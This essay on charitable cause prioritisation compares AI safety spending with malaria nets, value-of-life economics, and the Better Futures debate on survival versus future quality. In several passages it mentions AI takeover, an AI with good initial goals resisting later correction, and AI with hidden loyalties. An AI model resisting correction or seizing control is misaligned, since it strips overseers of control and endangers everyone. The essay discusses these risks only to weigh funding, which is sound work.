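The calculation is easiest in powers of ten, where 1x is 0 and 1,000x is 3. In this example, the prior is centred on 1x with a standard deviation of 1, so about two-thirds of projects fall between 0.1x and 10x. An AI safety project is then estimated to be worth 1,000x, with a standard error of 2. The weight on the estimate is 1 / (1 + 4) = 0.2, so the new central value is 0.2 × 3 = 0.6, and 10^0.6 is about 4x. With a standard error of 0.5, the weight is 0.8 and the central value is about 250x.

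Those answers are medians, but a donor who maximises expected value needs the mean. The mean is higher because a project can be far better than the median but can't have a negative value on this scale. The table also includes GiveWell's $276 million net grant, whose published range implies an error of about 0.43.

| Project | Estimate | Error | Median after correction | Mean after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
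| AI safety, rough estimate | 1,000x | 2 | 4x | 33x |
| AI safety, good estimate | 1,000x | 0.5 | 250x | 430x |
| Malaria nets | 16x | 0.43 | 10x | 16x |

The nets beat the rough AI estimate on the median and lose to it by a factor of two on the mean. About a quarter of the AI project's mean comes from a 0.4% chance that it really is better than 1,000x, so the choice turns on how a donor feels about long shots. (The correction may be too harsh on the nets, because GiveWell has already discounted its weaker evidence. It cut the estimated effect of malaria on later income by 70%, for example.)

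On an ordinary scale, where projects can also do harm, the argument is much stronger. Suppose the prior is centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and the error is always as large as the estimate, as it might be for a back-of-the-envelope guess. An estimate of *X* then corrects to *X* / (1 + *X*²), so an estimate of 1 becomes 0.5, 10 becomes 0.1, and 1,000 becomes 0.001. Above 1, a bigger estimate with no better evidence makes a project look worse.

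### What the correction depends on

The prior is as open to dispute as the estimate. If its standard deviation is 2 instead of 1, the rough AI estimate, once corrected, has a median of 32x and a mean above 6,000x, which is more than the original estimate. A prior this wide already assumes that a few projects are a million times better than the benchmark. Health league tables give some idea of how much health programmes vary in cost-effectiveness, but they include no attempts to prevent extinction. The formula doesn't determine whether the prior for AI safety should be based on the record of ordinary charities. A sceptic can say that it should, and a longtermist can reply that ordinary charities never had the chance to affect everyone who will ever live.

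Better evidence helps whichever prior is used. With the original prior, a second, independent estimate of 1,000x with the same error would raise the median from 4x to 10x. Estimates of AI risk are seldom independent, though, because the people who make them read one another's work.

Any division of money between AI safety and other causes implies a value for AI safety, even if the donor would rather not put a number on it. If nets avert a death for every $3,800, a donor who can't choose between giving $10 million to nets and $10 million to AI safety is treating the AI work as worth about 2,600 lives. If only people alive today count, that means believing the work lowers the chance of extinction by about three in ten million. The donor may have good reasons to trust a grantmaker's judgment over a spreadsheet, particularly when the spreadsheet's inputs are guesses, but can still use the implied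 number to check the decision. A donor who thinks the work reduces the risk by far more than that should give to AI safety, and one who thinks it reduces the risk by far less should give to nets.

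## Common units for present lives and existential risk

About 8.2 billion people are alive, so lowering the chance of extinction by 0.01 percentage points saves an expected 820,000 of them. If that reduction costs $1 billion, each life saved costs about $1,200. GiveWell puts the average cost of saving a life at $3,500 to $5,500, depending on the charity, for grants it made to its top charities from 2022 to 2024. Reducing extinction risk then looks three to five times as cost-effective as the best health charities, even without counting people not yet born.

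The weak point is the 0.01, which nobody has measured.

| Cut in extinction risk from $1 billion | Expected lives saved | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 points | 8.2 million | $120 |
| 0.01 points | 820,000 | $1,200 |
| 0.001 points | 82,000 | $12,000 |
| 0.0001 points | 8,200 | $120,000 |

The two kinds of giving break even at a cut of between 0.002 and 0.004 points.

The health figures also need some adjustment, because they are averages and the next grant may buy less. Health charities also mostly save young children, who have more years ahead of them than the average person. Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) sets a bar of $100 per year of healthy life. If extinction would cost the average person 40 such years, the $1 billion project meets that bar if it reduces the risk by 0.003 percentage points, so the break-even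 point barely changes.

### What governments pay to avoid a death

Charity evaluators ask how cheaply money can save a life, while governments more often ask whether a safety rule is worth its cost. Benefit-cost analysis is a way to decide this by converting all of the rule's effects into money, which requires a price for small changes in the risk of dying.

That price is the *value of a statistical life*, the amount a society will pay to reduce risks of death enough to prevent one death on average. Suppose each of 10,000 people would pay $1,420 to lower their risk of dying this year by 1 in 10,000. Together they would pay $14.2 million, and on average one fewer of them would die. The US Department of Transportation uses $14.2 million for 2025, up from $9.1 million for 2012.

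Economists get such figures by asking people what they would pay or by observing their choices, such as how much extra pay they demand for dangerous jobs. Both methods measure how people trade money against small risks to themselves. Applying the results to the death of everyone at once is a large extrapolation, and it may give too low a value, since people may care more about a risk that humanity shares than about the same risk to themselves alone.

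According to Bloomberg Law's *EPA Clean Air Rules to No Longer Gauge Savings to Human Health* (2026), the US Environmental Protection Agency will no longer put a dollar value on the lives saved by its rules on fine particles and ozone, because it considers past estimates too uncertain. Newsday reported that Kip Viscusi, who helped develop the government's method, called a zero value for expected lives saved "unprecedented". Leaving an uncertain benefit out of the total treats it as zero, which is rarely the best estimate.

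Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, apply the standard method to disasters that would kill at least 5 billion people. They propose a ten-year American programme of vaccine research, pathogen monitoring, nuclear diplomacy and AI safety work, costing less than $400 billion, of which AI accounts for at most $10 billion. They assume that it would lower the risk of such a disaster by at least 0.1 points over the decade. The calculation then runs as follows:

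- Each American's risk of death falls by about 0.055 points, which saves 181,500 of 330 million people on average.
- At $7 million per life, the lowest value the Department of Transportation was using, that is worth $1.27 trillion.
- If the whole benefit arrives after ten years and the government discounts it at 7% a year, it is worth $646 billion today.

The programme passes the cost-benefit test, and about four-fifths of the benefit goes to Americans alive in 2025. With a risk reduction of 0.5 percentage points, which Shulman and Thornley consider more likely, a higher value of life and a 3% discount rate, the benefits exceed the costs twentyfold. But under the cautious assumptions, the programme fails if it reduces the risk by less than 0.06 points. They support the 0.1 figure with a thought experiment in which many worlds like ours adopt the programme, and they expect it to prevent a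 disaster in at least one in a thousand. The thought experiment makes the claim easier to picture but adds no evidence for it.

### Jones's estimate for AI

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones begins by comparing AI risk with Covid-19, which carried a mortality risk of about 0.3%. Americans responded to the pandemic by cutting back economic activity, and gave up nearly 4% of GDP. Many experts think the risk from AI over the next decade is at least as large, so a similar effort might make sense. Jones treats the comparison as only suggestive, because the pandemic was short and few people think 4% was the ideal amount.

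If a life is valued at $10 million, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's GDP per person ($85,000). Spread over twenty years, that is more than 5% of GDP a year, provided the money removes the whole risk.

The model relaxes that last condition. A typical person divides income between consumption and safety for a period of *T* years, after which humanity either dies out or survives. If *x* is safety spending, the risk is:

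δ(*x*) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−α*x*)

Here δ₀ is the risk with no spending, φ is the share of it that money can remove, and α is how quickly money removes it. The person should spend until another dollar on safety is worth no more than another dollar of consumption. At that point:

safety spending ÷ consumption = (% fall in risk from 1% more spending) × remaining risk × value of life

In the model, the value of life is a multiple of consumption. In the baseline case, the existential risk is 1% and arrives after ten years. Spending can remove up to half of this risk, and spending a full year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. The best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

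| Change from the baseline | Best annual spending, % of GDP |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8 |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3 |
| Money can remove only 20% of the risk | 5.9 |
| A year's GDP eliminates 20% of the removable part | 7.2 |
| Danger arrives after 20 years | 10.2 |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5 |

Jones then ran 10 million simulations, drawing the initial risk from 0–2%, the share of it that can be removed from 0–100%, the share of this removable risk that spending a year's GDP would eliminate from 0–99%, the value of life from $5–15 million, and the period from 5–20 years. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65.1% of the simulations and zero in 33.1%, mostly where the risk was low and spending did little to reduce it. The paper's main finding is therefore that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified in most scenarios, even if future generations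 count for nothing. Counting one future generation raised average optimal spending to 18.4% of GDP.

The March 2025 version of the paper appears to contain a mistake that undermines this finding. The model measures spending per decade, so the value of a life, 180 years of consumption, should be entered as 18 decades. The paper uses 180 instead, which makes safety look ten times as valuable as it should. In the baseline case, spending a year's GDP lowers the risk by a quarter of a percentage point. At $10 million per life, that reduction is worth $25,000 per person, but it costs $85,000 per person. The recommended policy costs about $134,000 per person over the decade and lowers the risk by a third of a point, which is worth about $33,000.

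With consistent units, optimal spending in the baseline case is zero, and spending anything is justified in only about one simulation in six. Large spending is then justified only if the risk is higher or later generations count to some degree. An initial risk of 5%, which is within the range of typical answers in the survey of AI researchers that Jones cites, brings optimal spending back to about 8% of GDP. Keeping the original 1% risk but counting one future generation gives about 5% of GDP.

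### How much risk is faster growth worth?

AI could also make people much richer, and the value-of-life approach can weigh that against the danger. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) models a planner who acts for humanity as a whole. Without transformative AI, which the paper defines as AI that performs every economically valuable task better than people, consumption grows by 1.75% a year. If such an AI takes over the main decisions, growth reaches 30% a year if it serves people well, and everyone dies if it does not.

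Under their preferred assumptions, including a 3% discount rate, the planner would accept the AI in these cases:

- a single immediate risk of extinction, only if it is below 0.28%
- certain extinction at a later date, only if it is at least 196 years away
- a risk that an AI with good goals at first causes extinction after 50 years, only if it is below 1.2% (with an immediate risk of 0.003% on top)
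- a risk that keeps rising with the logarithm of consumption, never

The result depends almost entirely on θ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. When θ is above 1, even unlimited wealth has only limited value, so it can't make up for much risk of death. The 0.28% threshold assumes that θ is 1.5. The planner would accept an immediate risk of up to 45% if θ is 1, but only about 0.001% if θ is 2. Economists estimate θ from how people treat their own income and savings, and Growiec and Prettner acknowledge that this may be a poor guide to how humanity should treat extinction. The threshold is best read as an illustration of how much the choice of θ matters.

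They also calculate how much consumption the planner would give up for complete safety if nobody can stop the AI. With θ at 1, the planner would give up to 87.5% of consumption every year, forever, to avoid a 10% chance of immediate extinction. That is less of a sacrifice than it sounds. At 30% growth, consumption rises eightfold in about seven years, so people who give up seven-eighths of it are always about seven years behind where they would have been. The early years would still be terrible, since people would begin with an eighth of what they consume today.

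### Willingness to pay and the next dollar

Growiec and Prettner conclude that the world spends far too little on AI safety. Willingness to pay alone doesn't support this conclusion, which also requires evidence that spending reduces the risk. A town might be willing to give half its income to prevent an earthquake, for example, even though no amount of spending could prevent one. Their model estimates only what complete safety would be worth.

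A project can also be worth funding for a government but not for a donor who could save more lives per dollar elsewhere. If the $400 billion programme lowers the risk by 0.1 percentage points, it saves at least 5 million expected lives worldwide, at up to $80,000 each. That is far below the $14.2 million that American regulators will pay to save a life, but about fifteen to twenty times what GiveWell's top charities need. Even if the programme lowers the risk by 0.5 points, each life costs up to $16,000. These figures are averages for a programme that covers more than AI, so the AI part could be much more or much less cost-effective.

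The baseline assumptions in Jones are less favourable still. If the country is the United States, the first $1 billion lowers the risk by about 0.00001 percentage points, roughly a thousandth of the cut assumed at the start of this section. Counting everyone in the world, that saves about 1,000 expected lives at $1 million each. The model uses a smooth curve to describe spending in the trillions of dollars, so it is of little use to a donor assessing a field that spends a few billion. If the best projects are funded first, the next billion could do far more than the curve implies.

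A large gap between what a society should be willing to pay and what it spends is a reason to look for projects, but a donor still has to estimate what each project would achieve before choosing among them.

### Counting people who don't exist yet

Extinction would also prevent every later generation from living. How much that adds to the loss depends on the number of future people, how much each counts, and how long humanity would otherwise last.

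Suppose the population stays at 8.2 billion. If *d* is the annual discount rate and *m* is the annual chance of extinction from any cause, surviving the present danger is worth about 1/(*d* + *m*) years of life for the whole population. The table applies this formula to the project that removes 0.01 points of risk for $1 billion.

| Discount rate | Later extinction risk per year | Years that count | Cost per year of life |
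|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.2% | 31 | $39 |
| 3% | one in a million | 33 | $37 |
| 0% | 0.2% | 500 | $2.40 |
| 0% | one in a million | 1 million | about a tenth of a cent |

With a 3% discount rate, the long future is almost irrelevant. Without discounting, the later risk changes the result two-thousandfold.

Governments have good reasons to discount future money, since they could invest money they have today and people may be richer later. Neither reason implies that a year of life matters less because it comes later. At a 3% annual discount rate, one death today is as bad as about 19 deaths a century from now, or 370 deaths two centuries from now. Many philosophers find that indefensible. They accept discounting future lives only for the chance that nobody will be there to live them, which *m* already covers.

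The calculation also depends on population ethics, the study of how to value outcomes in which different people exist. On one view, failing to create a happy person harms nobody, so only people alive now count and the cost remains about $1,200 per life. On the total view, every additional happy life makes the world better. If the population grows at a rate *n*, *d* then becomes *d* − *n*, as Growiec and Prettner point out. If only average welfare matters, *d* stays the same. On the total view, when *d* + *m* is close to *n*, a small change in any of the three can multiply the answer many times over, and if *n* is larger than *d* + *m*, the sum is infinite.

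Shulman and Thornley have a political reason for leaving out most of the value of future generations. A government that treated the absence of those generations as an overwhelming loss would have to impose extreme costs on voters for tiny reductions in risk, for example by cutting pensions to build sealed underground colonies. No democracy would keep such a policy for long. They argue that policies based on ordinary benefit-cost analysis would reduce existential risk by almost as much, and that those who care about the far future should persuade people to pay voluntarily for extras such as refuges.

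### Thorstad's argument and the time of perils

People who think extinction is likely often conclude that preventing it has astronomical value. The philosopher David Thorstad argues that a high risk can count against this conclusion, because a civilisation that survives this century may not survive the next few.

Suppose each century of human life has value *v* and every century carries the same extinction risk *r*. A civilisation that survives this century can then expect 1/*r* more centuries, worth *v*/*r*. Removing a fraction *f* of this century's risk raises the chance of survival by *f* × *r*, so the gain is:

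*f* × *r* × *v*/*r* = *f* × *v*

Eliminating all of this century's risk is worth one century of human life, whether that risk is 1% or 50%, because the risk cancels out of the calculation. That is an enormous good, but worth far less than a million-year future. A fixed reduction, such as 0.01 percentage points, is worth less when the risk in later centuries is higher.

The usual reply is that humanity is living through a *time of perils*, a period of unusually high risk after which risk falls to a very low level. The length of that period matters a great deal. In the table, the risk is 17% per century during the period and one in 10,000 per century afterwards.

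| Dangerous period | Expected further centuries if humanity survives this one |
|---|---|
| Ends after this century | 10,000 |
| Lasts ten centuries in all | 1,900 |
| Lasts fifty centuries in all | 7 |
| Never ends | 6 |

If the danger lasts fifty centuries, the safe era adds almost no expected value, because humanity will probably not reach it. The reply therefore works only if the risk falls soon, falls very far and stays low.

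Economics offers one reason to expect this. As Jones summarises it, work by Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell suggests that people may now be advanced enough to face serious risks but not rich enough to spend sufficiently on safety. Richer societies would spend more on safety, so faster growth might shorten the dangerous period. This mechanism works best where consumption causes the risk and governments can respond in time. It is less reassuring where new technology causes the risk, since wealth may also speed up the discovery of further dangers.

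Some people expect settlements on other planets to protect humanity. These settlements would help against an asteroid or a pandemic, but a hostile AI could follow people into space.

A more direct argument concerns advanced AI. If the main danger is a single transition to systems more capable than people, surviving it could leave humanity with systems that prevent later disasters. Growiec and Prettner question this because an AI that starts with good goals could resist later correction, or side effects could build up under it for decades. They also note that AI could lower other risks but also raise them, for instance by designing pathogens.

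Even a 1% chance that the danger ends after this century makes the expected future over 100 centuries long, compared with about six if the danger never ends. But nearly all of that value comes from the 1% chance, so a donor who relied on it would be betting on a possibility they think is probably false. Thorstad's argument doesn't affect the value of saving people alive today, and the $1,200 figure would be the same even if humanity were certain to die out in 2200.

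### Goods without a shared unit

Even two funders of the same malaria nets need a conversion rate to compare their estimates of value. Coefficient Giving estimates that 1,000 times its own benchmark is roughly 4.5 times GiveWell's. Both benchmarks concern human health and income, so researchers can work out the conversion by valuing the same programmes in both.

Animal welfare is harder to express in common units. To compare a campaign against cages with AI safety research, a donor needs to know how many hens the campaign helps, for how long and by how much, and then how a year of a hen's suffering compares with a year of human life. Better research could narrow the uncertainty about the campaign's effects. It can also inform the comparison with human life by showing what hens are capable of feeling, but someone could know all of that and still not know how to weigh the two. Willingness to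 pay doesn't help either, because hens can't pay and what people would pay on their behalf measures human sympathy.

An analyst can always choose a number to convert one kind of benefit into another. Rethink Priorities' cross-cause tool did this when it measured animal projects in DALYs, the same unit as health programmes. But if a donor thinks a hen's suffering counts for a thousandth of the chosen amount, the estimated benefit of a campaign for hens falls a thousandfold, even though the facts about the campaign are the same.

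Some philosophers conclude that such goods have no exact exchange rate. A donor might be unable to choose between saving 1,000 people and freeing 10 million hens from cages. If the two were exactly equal in value, saving 1,001 people would be better than freeing the hens, yet most people who were torn before would still be torn. Uncertainty about the true rate could also explain this hesitation. But if there is no true rate, more research will not find one, and the donor may reasonably fund both.

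## Preventing extinction or improving the future that follows

The calculations so far accounted for how long humanity might last but not how good the future would be. A donor who cares about the long run can try to help humanity survive, for example by stockpiling protective equipment against an engineered pandemic. The donor can also aim for a *trajectory change*, a lasting change in how good the future is if humanity survives, for example by stopping a government from using AI to hold power forever.

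An AI takeover doesn't fit neatly into either class, because the AI might kill everyone or leave most people alive but powerless. When Toby Tremlett (2025) announced a debate on the two kinds of work, one reader guessed that only about a third of takeovers would lead to human extinction. Even if humans died out, the AI would probably build its own civilisation, which might or might not be worth anything. A permanent dictatorship is also hard to classify. Humanity could survive it, but it would still be an existential catastrophe in the usual sense if it destroyed most of humanity's potential.

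MacAskill's *Better Futures* (2025), a series of essays from the research organisation Forethought, makes the fullest case for improving the quality of the future. Forethought's *Supplement* (2025) to the series distinguishes this goal from ensuring survival by the value of the future that results. It sets the value of extinction at 0 and that of a "best feasible future", at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, at 100%. Any future within 0.1 percentage points of zero counts as a failure to survive. A takeover by an AI with worthless goals is therefore in the same category as extinction, while a dictatorship worth 2% of the best feasible future is a failure of quality.

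If value grows in proportion to the resources people use, a free and happy civilisation that never leaves the solar system is worth far less than 0.1% of one that fills the reachable universe. Under this definition, permanently settling for the smaller civilisation would, oddly, count as failing to survive. A contributor to the EA Forum's *Better Futures Discussion Thread* warned against thinking of such futures as barren, since all the joy in them would be real.

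### From trajectory changes to significance, persistence and contingency

Bostrom argued in 2003 that total utilitarianism implies maximising the chance that humanity eventually settles space, as Greaves and MacAskill recount in *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021). He also proposed "maxipok", the rule of thumb that one should maximise the probability of an okay outcome, meaning any outcome that avoids existential disaster. Someone who follows this rule has no reason to distinguish between an acceptable future and a superb one.

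Beckstead (2013), in *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*, defended the broader aim of doing what is best for the general trajectory of our descendants over millions of years and longer. Preventing extinction is one way to do that. Toby Ord later plotted the value of humanity at each moment as a curve in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, so that the area under the curve is the value of the whole future. Extinction cuts the curve off, and a trajectory change raises or lowers it. If the curve returns to its old path after a century, the change hardly affects the total area, so *Past and future trajectory changes* requires such changes to be "sticky".

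MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder (2022), in *The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework*, split the value of a lasting change into three factors:

value due to an action = significance × persistence × contingency

Significance is the average value the new state of affairs adds per year, and persistence is how long it lasts. Contingency is the share of that time during which the state would not have existed without the action. Suppose a treaty adds 10 units of value a year for 1,000 years, but other people would have secured it 50 years later. Only 50 of the 1,000 years are due to securing it now, so contingency is 5% and the action is worth 500 units instead of 10,000.

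Extinction scores very high on persistence, but perhaps lower on contingency than people assume. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill thinks that if humans died out but most other mammals survived, another species would more likely than not eventually build a civilisation. He also gives about even odds that aliens would settle our part of the cosmos if no civilisation from Earth did. If these replacement civilisations were as good as ours, preventing human extinction might be worth 75% less than it seems. This discount doesn't apply to a takeover by an expanding AI, because the AI would occupy the space itself.

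### Survival times value

If an extinct humanity contributes nothing to the future, its expected value is a product:

expected value = chance of survival × value of the future given survival

Forethought's *Introducing Better Futures* uses an 80% chance of surviving this century and a future worth 10% of the best feasible one, which gives an expected value of 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08. Removing all risk of extinction raises this to 0.10, a gain of 0.02. Reaching the best feasible future without changing the risk raises it to 0.80, a gain of 0.72, or 36 times as much. The first two rows below use Forethought's figures, and the third uses a much lower chance of survival.

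| Chance of survival | Value given survival | Gain from removing all risk | Gain from reaching the best future | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10% | 0.02 | 0.72 | 36 |
| 65% | 50% | 0.175 | 0.325 | 1.9 |
| 20% | 50% | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.25 |

Quality is the larger problem whenever the first percentage is higher than the second. The product also assumes the future is good on balance. If it is bad, for example because it contains more suffering than happiness, raising the chance of survival makes things worse.

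These ratios compare the sizes of two problems, not the returns on working on them. Nobody has a project that would deliver the whole 0.72, and the advantage of improving the future can vanish for projects that people might fund. Suppose that, if humanity survives, there is a 10% chance of a permanent dictatorship worth 2% of the best future. For the average to be 10%, the other futures must be worth about 11%. Making dictatorship one percentage point less likely then adds 0.0007, while making extinction one point less likely adds 0.001. Preventing either one only gets people an ordinary future. The order reverses if the dictatorship is much worse than extinction. If it is worth −20% of the best future, making it one point less likely adds 0.0027.

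Forethought tries to estimate returns using the three-factor framework. It guesses that the shortfall in quality is about 100 times as large a problem as the risk to survival and 10 to 100 times as neglected, but that work on it is 10 to 100 times less tractable. The differences in neglectedness and tractability roughly cancel, so the product favours work on quality by a factor of about 100. Yet Forethought concludes only that the two causes are at least roughly comparable, which suggests that it doesn't put much weight on this calculation.

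It also argues that the worlds we save will tend to be bad ones. Suppose the world is equally likely to be well run, with a 2% risk of catastrophe and a future worth 19%, or badly run, with a 38% risk and a future worth 1%. The average risk is still 20% and the average future is still worth 10%. But if someone prevents a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened, there is a 95% chance that the world is badly run, and its future is worth only 1.9% on average. Work on survival is then worth about a fifth of what the averages suggest. The size of this correction depends on the invented numbers, but its direction is plausible.

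### Is a very good future a narrow target?

The argument depends most on the 10% figure. Moorhouse and MacAskill's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025) defends the idea behind that figure, that most futures fall far short of the best. A rich and peaceful society could still mistreat digital minds, stay much too small, or fill the universe with a kind of life that has little value.

In one of their models, the value of the future is the product of five independent factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The average future is worth 0.03, and one at the 99.9th percentile is worth 0.48, about fifteen times as much. The gap is this large mainly because the factors are multiplied. If they are averaged instead, the average future is worth 0.5 and one at the 99.9th percentile about 0.87, so the average future is worth more than half as much as the one at the 99.9th percentile.

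Moorhouse and MacAskill call a moral view "fussy" if few futures come close to the best by its standards, and "easygoing" if many do. Views on which value grows in line with resources are fussy, because even a civilisation that used the whole Milky Way perfectly would be using only one of some 20 billion reachable galaxies. An upper limit on value doesn't necessarily make a view easygoing. If good and bad things count separately and the limit is low, devoting one part in 10²² of resources to bad things can halve the value of a universe-wide civilisation. On the only easygoing view they find, bads are subtracted from goods before the limit is applied, and the limit applies to the difference humanity makes. They think this view has serious problems.

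A gamble shows how demanding this is. If a future is worth 10% of the best one, a guarantee of it is no better than a 10% chance of the best future and a 90% chance of extinction. Many people would find that gamble appalling even if the guaranteed future were only fairly pleasant. Moorhouse and MacAskill reply, fairly, that one can think a gamble has the better expected outcome and still think it wrong to take. But anyone who doesn't accept the valuation has no reason to accept the 36-fold ratio. In one of their examples, averaging over three moral views puts a "common-sense utopia" at 53% of the best. If every surviving future were that good, the ratio would fall to 3.5. They note that the average depends on an arbitrary choice about how to put the three views on one scale.

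### Would later people correct the errors?

People can hit a narrow target if they aim at it well. Very few arrangements of metal can fly, but engineers routinely build aeroplanes. Future people, with superintelligent advisers and plenty of time, might work out what is valuable and bring it about without help from a donor in 2026.

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) casts doubt on this. People agree today about health and wealth partly because these help with almost any goal. With much better technology, someone who wants to maximise pleasure and someone who wants to satisfy preferences would build very different worlds. Past moral progress often came from mistreated groups campaigning for themselves, but chickens can't do that, and people could design digital minds that never complain. AI advisers could correct factual mistakes while leaving people with different values just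 as far apart, and some people won't want the advice.

The essay puts more hope in trade. If a minority cares about doing what is best and others mostly want something else, each side can give up what it values less. These considerations have moved MacAskill's estimate of the value of the future, given survival, from under 1% to nearly 10%, and then to 5–10%. If the chance of survival is 80%, an estimate of 1% makes the shortfall in quality about 400 times as large a problem as extinction, while an estimate of 10% makes it 36 times as large. Argument alone changed the ratio elevenfold, which is a reason not to rely on any particular figure.

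### Can present choices last?

The usual objection to trajectory changes is that their effects fade. Empires fall and constitutions change, so a reform that matters now may make no difference in 10,000 years, whereas extinction is permanent.

MacAskill argues that advanced AI could end this constant change. A dominant government could train an AI to enforce a constitution, keep copies of it in several places, and consult the original whenever later versions seemed to drift. Rulers might live indefinitely, or design successors who share their values. If star systems are easy to defend, whoever settles them first could keep them. Control needn't be permanent from the start, because a regime secure for ten years could use them to secure the next twenty, and those to secure the next forty. MacAskill expects events this century to settle about a third of the variance in the value of the future,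 mostly through routes other than extinction or AI takeover.

The economist Robin Hanson replies in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* that even a power that dominated Earth would face competition from aliens in roughly a billion years. Its control might then not last forever, but it could still last far longer than the argument needs. A more serious doubt is whether anyone will achieve such control. Thorstad (2021), in *The scope of longtermism*, suggests more generally that long-term effects settle fewer decisions than many longtermists suppose.

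MacAskill's best reply is that someone who thinks nobody can predict which civilisation would be better has no long-term reason to prevent an AI takeover, since the AI would build a civilisation too. A sceptic can answer that judging a civilisation run by an AI with arbitrary goals to be worse than ours is easier than judging which of two human superpowers would run the better one. That seems right, but it makes predictability a matter of degree, so some trajectory changes may be predictable enough to be worth funding.

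### Which changes are improvements, and who could make them?

Preventing extinction is a fairly clear aim, but improving the future requires a view about which direction is better, and plausible reforms can backfire. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures*, a critical reply on the EA Forum, gives the example of a space treaty that sets rules now, before a superintelligent AI could help write better ones. On LessWrong, a reader of *How to make the future better* worried that spreading power widely, which MacAskill favours to protect against dictators, might create competition that derails philosophical progress.

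MacAskill proposes aiming for a position from which people can still choose well, rather than for a particular utopia. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) therefore recommends delaying claims to resources in space and putting expiry dates on major new laws and institutions. Intelsat, the international satellite project, is a precedent. It began under interim agreements, which its members replaced about nine years later. Expiry dates make sense on most moral views because they leave room to fix mistakes, but they also give whoever holds power when the rules expire another chance to rewrite them.

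The essay's other proposals include legal protections for AI systems and safeguards against AI-assisted coups. MacAskill expects many of the ideas to prove misguided or even harmful, so the list is more a research programme than a set of grants ready for funding. Forethought points out that AI safety looked just as unpromising a decade ago, when donors had almost nowhere to send money. That example shows that a vague cause can become a working field, but not how often this happens.

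### The 2025 debate week

The EA Forum held its Existential Choices Debate Week from 17 to 23 March 2025, before Forethought published the series. Users marked how strongly they agreed or disagreed that extra effort "on the margin" does more good by "reducing the chance of our extinction" than by "increasing the value of futures where we survive". "On the margin" referred to the next talented person or funder with no prior preference, so the question included tractability. "Our" meant all intelligent life originating on Earth, so a future in which happy AIs had wiped out humanity would not count as extinction. The vote measured only the opinions of forum users who chose to take part. The organisers showed the final result as an image in *Best of: Existential Choices Week*, without figures in the text.

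Tractability was one of the main issues in the EA Forum's *Existential Choices Debate Week* (2025). The title of one essay on the event's page is a question about whether anyone can increase the value of the future. According to another, other civilisations would recover at least 84% of the cosmic resources we would have used, which would weaken the case for preventing extinction. Some voters preferred extinction prevention because people with very different values can support it. Others thought the future might contain so much suffering that survival alone was not a safe goal.

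The definitions caused as much difficulty as the arguments. One reader's vote depended on whether a takeover that left people alive counted as extinction. Another pointed out that preventing a takeover might be the best way both to prevent extinction and to improve the future, just as avoiding a car crash protects both a person's life and their later health. The forum user jackva thought the debate had no clear benefit, because few interventions fall predictably into one class, and that it risked making the movement look out of touch. This objection is strong against ranking the two classes as wholes but weaker against comparing particular projects within AI.

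### What the choice means for AI work

Making AI obey its developer lowers the risk of a takeover by the AI, but it could also help the developer take over. A donor who cares only about survival may be satisfied with obedience, but one who also cares about how good the future is will want tests for hidden loyalties, AI systems that refuse to help with coups, and military AI from more than one supplier. They might also fund research on which values to give an AI, so that the future is still worth something if people lose control of the AI.

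The two aims sometimes conflict. A country with a long lead in AI can slow down to make its systems safe, but it also gains dangerous power over everyone else. Forethought therefore prefers a lead shared among democracies or divided among several companies. Legal rights for AIs pose a similar difficulty. Paying AIs for their work might give them less reason to rebel, but giving them the vote could hand control to a population that can copy itself.

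Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *The Case For Trying To Make Good Futures Better*, described being persuaded by the series, though the pseudonymous author now works for Forethought. Tremlett (2026), in *Better Futures Highlight Week*, invited critiques on the EA Forum in April. MacAskill's own work has become more practical. Forethought's *William MacAskill* page lists articles from March 2026 on the character of AI systems and on concrete projects to prepare for AGI.

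Such projects may have little time to produce results. AI safety took many years to become a field, and Forethought concedes that work in the newest areas looks comparatively better if AGI is at least three years away. A donor who expects AGI sooner has more reason to fund tests for hidden loyalties, which existing AI safety teams could start on now, than to build a new field of space governance.

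## Worldview diversification

A *worldview* is a set of moral, empirical and methodological assumptions that yields its own ranking of causes. *Worldview diversification* means dividing resources among several worldviews instead of giving everything to the most favoured one. For example, a donor who can't decide how much hens or future generations count can fund several causes, each of which ranks first under a different worldview.

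Karnofsky made the case for worldview diversification in 2016, starting from a comparison between malaria nets and campaigns against caging hens. Nets saved a year of human life for about $100. The campaigns spared about 200 hens per dollar, and if that made two years of each hen's life 25% better, $1 bought the equivalent of 100 good hen-years. The campaigns were therefore 10,000 times as good as nets for someone who values a hen's year as much as a person's, and worthless for someone who thinks hens don't suffer. It would be a coincidence if the two were about equal, since a hen's year would have to be worth about a ten-thousandth of a person's.

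This seems to be an argument against diversifying. If one worldview has far better opportunities than the rest, a donor who splits the money wastes most of it. Coefficient Giving's *Worldview Diversification*, a restatement published under the funder's new name, accepts this argument for donors with perfect information. It also concedes that philanthropists have less reason than investors to hedge, since philanthropy has no equivalent of going bankrupt.

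### Reasons for spreading the money

Coefficient Giving works with four worldviews:

- global health and wellbeing, which favours measurable gains, often for very poor people
- global catastrophic risk, which favours preventing unlikely but enormous disasters
- scientific and technological progress, which favours improvements in discovery that build on one another
- an animal-inclusive worldview, which extends moral concern beyond humans

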